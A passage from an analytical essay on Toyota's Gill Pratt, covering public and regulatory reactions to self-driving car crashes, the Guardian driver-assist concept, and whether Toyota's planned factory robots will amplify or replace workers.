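Awad and Levine, whose worry was the opposite of Pratt's, thought juries might be too lenient with carmakers when a human driver had also made a mistake. They suggested that federal safety rules might be needed. According to Awad and colleagues, an overreaction is most likely when a machine overrides a human driver who was doing the right thing. Toyota's Guardian, which corrects a human driver only when needed, carries that risk.

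### What happened after serious accidents

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, the first time an automated car had killed a pedestrian. The car did not brake, and its backup driver braked too late. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability but charged the backup driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This fits the finding that people blame the human more than the machine when both make mistakes.

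Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests. Toyota also paused its fully automated tests on US public roads, saying that the crash might affect its test drivers emotionally. Because this was a precaution for its staff, it is weak evidence of public attitudes. Arizona still allowed other self-driving cars, and Waymo opened a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs that December. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh the same month and sold its self-driving division two years later.

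Cruise's accident in October 2023 had worse consequences for the company, although the victim survived. A human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging, but allowed Waymo to keep operating. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

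A crash in Dallas in August 2026 began in almost the same way. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had detected him from 150 feet away and slowed from 24 miles per hour to about 5. He hit its rear side and later died in hospital. Waymo quickly released details of its car's speed and response, and police said nobody was at fault.

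The contrast with Cruise suggests that honesty matters, but the cars also behaved differently. Waymo's stopped, while Cruise's drove on with a woman underneath it. It is impossible to tell from these two cases how much of the reaction to Cruise was about concealment and how much about the dragging.

Public attention can still be unfair to machines. After a crash in Los Angeles in July 2026, MyNewsLA ran the headline *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reported Waymo's account, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and ran into the Waymo.

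US regulators have mostly demanded repairs while allowing robotaxi services to grow. They opened investigations in January 2026 after a Waymo hit a child outside a school in California and caused minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* also mentions that Waymo was about to start carrying passengers to and from San Francisco's airport. Later that year Waymo recalled 3,900 cars because of problems in construction zones, and the federal road safety agency found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. At about the same time, Waymo opened its Dallas service to the general public, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*.

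China reacted more broadly after more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, trapping passengers for up to two hours. A few weeks later, the government suspended new permits for the whole industry, which stopped companies from adding cars or expanding to new cities (Fortune, 2026). This is the clearest case of one company's failure holding back its competitors, though the government did not ban the technology.

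Regulators have been more tolerant still where a human shares control. In May 2016, a driver died in a Tesla that was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and Tesla went on selling such systems. Ten years later, a Tesla reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode, which requires a driver to supervise it, killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a California highway (Barmann (2026), in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*).

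"Nearly zero-tolerance" is therefore a poor description of what regulators have done. It is also doubtful as history, since early airbags killed nearly 300 Americans and the government responded by requiring safer designs, not by removing airbags from cars. But Pratt was talking about deaths caused by flaws in a machine, and the Dallas death was not one. A death clearly caused by a flaw in Waymo's software would be a harder test of public tolerance.

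### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued against waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared policies that would allow the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to the summary by Shariff and colleagues, allowing them at 10% would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and experience on the road would help them improve faster.

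The second effect matters more than the first. If cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of US driving, they would prevent about 350 of the 35,000 annual deaths Pratt cites. The large totals of lives saved depend on early cars leading to better and more widely used ones.

Pratt had already answered a similar argument in his conversation with Ackerman. He accepted the logic but warned against introducing technology that did not match what society expected. His caution could save lives if an early crash would provoke a backlash serious enough to delay safer cars. Suppose that, without the backlash, cars that were 75% safer would do half of all driving and prevent about 13,000 deaths a year. Delaying them by one year would lead to more deaths than the early cars would prevent in 37 years.

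The likelihood of such a backlash depends on how companies behave as well as on how many people die. Shariff and colleagues describe research on "betrayal aversion", in which people awarded higher damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. They suggest that grand promises of safety could make the public angrier when a self-driving car kills someone. The US record so far is somewhat reassuring, because the harshest penalties fell on individual companies and their competitors kept operating.

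Waymo's crash rates already beat RAND's 10% threshold by a wide margin in the cities where it operates, so the debate is now about how much more safety to require. Streetsblog NYC (2026), a street-safety publication, considers "safer than humans" too low a bar. Axios Dallas (2026) reported in August that there was still no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims. Pratt said in 2017 that his question would need an answer "in the very near future", but regulators have let robotaxis spread without agreeing on an answer.

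## Amplifying people rather than replacing them: the principle and Toyota's conduct

In 2023 Pratt told visitors to TRI that technology should amplify people's work instead of displacing them, "upholding the dignity of human work", as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2023), an SAE magazine, reported. He repeated the principle at the Ride AI conference in April 2025, saying the goal was to become more productive with a robot's help, not to sit on the couch while it did all the work. A robotaxi does not fit this principle, because it takes over a driver's whole job.

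Pratt's emphasis was different in his 2015 essay, where he expected capable robots to replace many workers. The two positions are compatible, because he was forecasting robots' effect on the economy in the essay and describing Toyota's intentions in the later talks. But those intentions do not make the forecast wrong, since a factory manager can use a machine to employ fewer workers even if an engineer designed it to help them.

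### The self-stopping loom

Pratt traces the principle to jidoka, which Toyota translates as "automation with a human touch". Toyota began as a maker of textile machinery. A worker then had to stand at each loom, stop it when a thread broke and repair the thread. Toyota's new looms detected breaks and signalled for help, so one person could look after many. Pratt says that Japan was short of labour and that the looms were meant to make people more productive.

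Some invented numbers show what this does to jobs:

minders needed = looms running ÷ looms per minder

A mill with 100 looms and one minder at each employs 100 people. If each minder can watch ten looms, the mill needs only ten. Those ten people are now ten times as productive, so the loom has amplified them, but the other 90 have no work. To keep all 100, the mill would have to run 1,000 looms and sell ten times as much cloth.

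Lower prices would help, though probably not enough. If minders' wages make up a fifth of the price of cloth, the new looms save nine-tenths of that fifth, or 18% of the price. Few products sell ten times as much after an 18% price cut. Other costs would have to fall too, or customers would have to become richer or more numerous.

The economist James Bessen found in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the United States during the 19th century, yet the number of weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth. In the 20th century, demand stopped keeping pace with automation, and textile jobs fell steeply.

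The loom is therefore evidence that a machine can amplify each worker, but not that it keeps every job. The word "replace" can also apply loosely, since the loom completely replaced one human task, watching for broken threads, and amplified whoever was left to do the repairs.

### Guardian and Chauffeur

Pratt applied the principle to cars through two systems, Guardian and Chauffeur. Chauffeur does all the driving, while Guardian lets a person drive and steps in briefly when it predicts a crash. In the 2017 speech that Toyota Research Institute published, Pratt said the two use basically the same software to perceive the road and plan a path, but differ in when they engage.

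Pratt has framed the choice as who should guard whom. In a level 2 car, the person guards the machine and has to watch it for hours, which people do badly. With Guardian, the machine guards the person, who stays busy driving.

In his January 2019 speech, *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES*, Pratt compared Guardian's controls to those of a modern fighter jet. The pilot's stick tells a computer what the pilot wants, and the computer moves the plane accordingly while keeping it within safe limits. A simple version for a car has the computer choose the command u that is closest to the driver's own command h, from the set S of commands that are safe at that moment:

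minimise |u − h|, with u in S

If the driver's command is already safe, Guardian passes it to the car unchanged, and the driver feels fully in control. As the driver approaches the limit of what is safe, Guardian starts to nudge the car back. Pratt stressed that Guardian blends control gradually rather than switching between person and machine.

Pratt's main example was a three-car crash on Interstate 80 in California, which a TRI test car happened to record. Engineers rebuilt the crash in simulation and then on a test track with a soft dummy car, and found that Guardian's best option was to accelerate out of the way. Pratt believed Guardian could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. This demonstrates the idea well but is weak evidence of safety, since the engineers knew what was coming and future crashes will differ from this one.

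Guardian must also avoid stepping in when nothing is wrong. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every half a million miles. If Guardian wrongly intervened once every 10,000 miles, it would do so about 50 times for every crash it had a chance to prevent. Most of these errors would be harmless nudges, but a sudden swerve could cause a crash. Guardian is easier to build than Chauffeur because it can miss a danger and leave the driver no worse off, but its mistaken interventions need to be very rare.

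Pratt also proposed Guardian as a second check on self-driving systems, which he called "belt-and-suspenders". If Chauffeur made a dangerous mistake once every million miles and Guardian caught 99% of them, the combined system would fail once every 100 million miles. But the 99% is plausible only if the two fail for different reasons. If they share perception software, Guardian may miss the same pedestrian that Chauffeur misses. Pratt also suggested using Guardian with another company's system, where it would be a more useful check. Toyota planned to fit Guardian to its e-Palette shuttles, whose operators could choose anyone's self-driving software.

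### What reached the road

In 2019 Pratt said Toyota would offer Guardian to the whole industry. The closest feature in Toyota's production cars is Proactive Driving Assist, which Toyota introduced in 2022. It brakes gently before bends and makes small steering or braking corrections near pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. It does much less than the system Pratt described, which could swerve around a car and return to its lane. Its benefit is hard to measure, because a small early correction leaves no crash or near miss to count.

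There is better evidence on three older technologies that Pratt called early forms of Guardian. Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang of the US road safety agency found in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009) that anti-lock brakes made almost no net difference to fatal crashes, because a rise in crashes in which cars ran off the road offset a fall in pedestrian deaths. Charles Farmer of the insurers' institute found in *Effects of Electronic Stability Control on Fatal Crash Risk* (2010) that stability control, which brakes single wheels to stop a skid, roughly halved a driver's risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash. His colleague Jessica Cicchino found in 2017 that automatic emergency braking, combined with a warning, halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front.

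Machines that correct a human driver can save many lives, although a sensible design does not guarantee that they will. Toyota made emergency braking standard on nearly all its US models years before Guardian was ready, and this may have improved safety more than Guardian has so far.

### Drifting cars and robots that need care

TRI has also taught cars to drift, or slide sideways through a bend under control. In 2024, with Stanford University, it had two driverless Toyota Supras drift close together around a track. Pratt told Ride AI that the main purpose was safety, because a car that can steer while its wheels are skidding could avoid a crash on ice. He also imagined a car that teaches its owner to drift.

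Teaching would be an unusually strong form of amplification, since people would keep the skill after the machine was switched off. Researchers could easily test whether the system teaches by training some drivers with it and others without it, then comparing how well both groups handle a skid in an ordinary car. Guardian could have the opposite effect if drivers who rely on it become less careful.

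Pratt has applied similar thinking to old age with "care-receiving" robots, which are meant to help older people feel needed by giving them something to look after. The aim is to amplify people's sense of purpose rather than their output.

The nearest good evidence on whether caring for a robot gives people purpose concerns Paro, a robotic baby seal. Wendy Moyle and colleagues gave it to people with dementia in a trial across 28 Australian care homes, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017). Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than they did a seal with its electronics disabled, but the working seal was not clearly better at improving mood or agitation. The trial measured comfort and engagement, so it does not settle the question of purpose.

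### Workers as teachers

Pratt wants people in factories to teach robots. He told Ride AI that many people like factory work but that repetition and strain can wear down "their spirit" and their bodies. Robots would do the dull parts, and factories could make a wider variety of goods. What one worker taught a robot could then spread to all the other robots, which Pratt compared to contributing to Wikipedia.

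Toyota has begun to work this way with ELEY, a two-armed robot on wheels. Workers wear devices shaped like ELEY's two-fingered hands while doing their normal jobs, and the robot learns from recordings of that work. After about 1,500 practice runs over two weeks, it could fold T-shirts almost without error, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *丰田将投放40万台自研轮式人形机器人“ELEY”* (2026). Toyota intends to send what a robot learns in one plant to robots in others.

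The idea has a precedent at Toyota. In 2014, human workers returned to replace some of the robots that forged crankshafts (Payne, 2014, *Toyota replaces some robots with human workers*). Mitsuru Kawai, who led the change, argued that people need to understand a job well enough to teach it to a machine.

However, the more efficiently robots share skills, the fewer teachers a company needs. If 60 plants use the same skill, one worker can teach it for all of them. TRI's 545 hours of demonstrations covered 532 tasks, and one person working 40-hour weeks could have recorded them in about 14 weeks. Factory robots must be far more reliable than TRI's experimental ones, so they will need more teaching. Even so, the number of teachers depends mainly on how often the work changes. Pratt's flexible factories would need more of them, since new products bring new tasks.

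Wikipedia is also an awkward comparison, because it has far more readers than writers and the writers work for free. Workers who record their skills give their employer something of lasting value and may reasonably ask to share in it. Pratt suggested in his 2015 essay that people could sell information about their preferences, and information about their skills would probably sell for more.

### Toyota's plan for 400,000 robots

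Toyota plans to put 150,000 robots in its own plants from 2028, and 250,000 in those of group companies and large suppliers, according to *400.000 neue Roboter* (Ciupek, 2026), which cites the newspaper Nikkei. All of Japan now has about 500,000 industrial robots. The group expects to spend about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) a year on renovating and rebuilding its factories.

Press accounts differ on what the total includes. IT之家 describes all 400,000 as humanoids. The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026), citing the trade publication Automotive World, reports that the number also covers other kinds of robot and replacements for existing equipment. The difference matters because replacing an old welding robot with a new one need not eliminate anyone's job. *Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028* (Blake, 2026) reports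 that Toyota has not disclosed the number of humanoids or how they and people will divide the work.

Pratt did not announce the plan, and ELEY comes from Toyota's Frontier Research Center in Japan, not Pratt's institute. The center presented the robot in December 2025, in Toyota's *Regarding the Frontier Research Center's Exhibition at World Robot Summit 2025 AICHI* (2025), as an answer to the country's shrinking workforce. ELEY weighs 50 kilograms and can raise itself from about 94 to 162 centimetres. The promise about people came from Hiroki Nakajima, an executive vice president, who said that the robots were not meant to replace humans and that Toyota wanted the two to coexist.

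Nakajima's statement describes an aim and does not commit Toyota to any number of jobs. Toyota could honour it for every current employee and still employ fewer people. Its car business has about 344,000 staff. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 150,000 robots replace old machines and each of the other half does a third of one person's work. That second half would do the work of 25,000 people, about 7% of the staff. If people stay for 40 years, some 8,600 leave each year, so Toyota could shed 25,000 jobs in three years without dismissing anyone, by not hiring people to replace those who leave.

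Toyota's past conduct suggests that it may also protect some workers' jobs more than others'. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, it planned to cut its temporary factory staff in Japan from 6,000 to 3,000, while its permanent employees there kept their jobs.

Some of Toyota's recent robots have taken over carrying and lifting. In March 2026, its plant in Woodstock, Ontario, put seven humanoids from Agility Robotics into regular use to move heavy containers, according to Tech Newsday's *Toyota deploys humanoid robots in factory* (2026). In Japan, a Toyota engineer explained in Toyota Times' *A Workplace for All* that weight limits bar women from many jobs that involve carrying parts. If robots do the carrying, people can move to jobs that are open to everyone, which is the most convincing form of amplification as long as those jobs exist.

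### Walden Robotics and Toyota Robotics

Toyota is also preparing to sell robots. Walden Robotics, a Toyota spinout, launched publicly in July 2026 with $300 million in funding at a $1.1 billion valuation. Toyota co-led the investment, joined by Nvidia and Boeing, according to Popa (2026), in *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and no legs*. Walden's chief, Russ Tedrake, previously led robotics research at TRI, so Walden is the venture with the clearest link to Pratt's institute. Its robots, which already work in a Toyota factory, have a humanoid upper body on wheels. Tedrake said people on the factory floor "aren't ready" for robots with legs.

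Chiang (2026) reported in *Toyota launches robotics unit, leveraging factory data* that in November Toyota set up a division, Toyota Robotics, which will use data from its factories to bring robots to market faster.

Toyota has less control over whether its robots amplify people or replace them once it sells the robots. In its own plants, Toyota can retrain people whose tasks a robot takes over, but a customer that buys the same robot may just want a smaller payroll. Walden's outside investors have little reason to turn that customer away.

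### The evidence on jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University compared employment in occupations where AI mostly automates work and those where it mostly assists. They combined US payroll records with data on how people use the chatbot Claude, and classed each occupation by whether people mostly handed over whole tasks or mostly worked with the chatbot to learn, check and improve. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but not in the second.

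In August 2026 the same economists found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This supports Pratt's view that how people use a technology matters, and it fits the Toyota illustration, in which newcomers bear the loss. But chatbots mostly affect office work, and employers may have chosen to automate jobs that were already in decline.

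Studies have reached conflicting results on whether factory robots reduce employment. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US regions between 1990 and 2007 in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito found the opposite for Japan in *Robots and Employment* (2024). They compared industries that used different kinds of robot, such as welding and assembly robots, whose prices fell at different rates. Industries whose robots became cheaper bought more of them and also employed more people.

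The likely explanation, as with the loom, is that production could rise fast enough to keep people employed, because Japanese manufacturers adopted robots early and sold much of their growing output abroad. Toyota may not be able to repeat this, because it already sells about 10 million vehicles a year in a mature market.

### Competition and labour shortages

Competition may force even a company that wants to keep its workers to cut jobs. Suppose factory labour makes up 10% of the cost of a car and robots could halve that labour cost. A carmaker that kept all its workers while making the same number of cars would have costs about 5% higher than a rival that did not, which could use up most of its profit.

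Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found a related effect in *Competing with Robots* (2020), a study of 55,390 French manufacturers. The 598 that adopted robots later employed more people, but they took business from competitors, and employment across their industries tended to fall. So Toyota could truthfully report that robots had created jobs in its own plants while workers at other carmakers lost theirs.

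Toyota answers partly that workers contribute more than their labour on the line. Its production system relies on them to find faults and suggest improvements, and Toyota maintains that only trained people will be able to think of further improvements, however many robots it installs. If so, a rival that dismissed its skilled workers might save money at first and then fall behind. This is a reason to keep experienced workers, though not necessarily all of them.

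Pratt's other answer is that factories throughout the world are short of workers. This argument is strong for Japan, where the population aged 15 to 64 has fallen from about 87 million in 1995 to about 74 million, or roughly 0.6% a year. At that rate it would take about 12 years to fall by 7%, the share of Toyota's work that robots took over in the illustration above. Robots introduced at that pace would fill jobs that nobody was available to take. Toyota already has 436 mobile robots moving parts around its Japanese plants. *Geekplus installs more than 400 autonomous mobile robots at multiple Toyota plants*, in Robotics & Automation News, links their use to the declining population.

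The argument is weaker elsewhere, since Toyota also builds cars in countries where many young people are looking for work. Labor shortages also depend partly on pay. When workers are scarce, employers have to offer higher wages or better conditions, and robots reduce some of that pressure. Automation could therefore hold down wages even if everyone stays employed. To show that its robots amplify people, Toyota would need to publish figures for pay and new hires, including temporary staff, at each plant as it introduces the robots.
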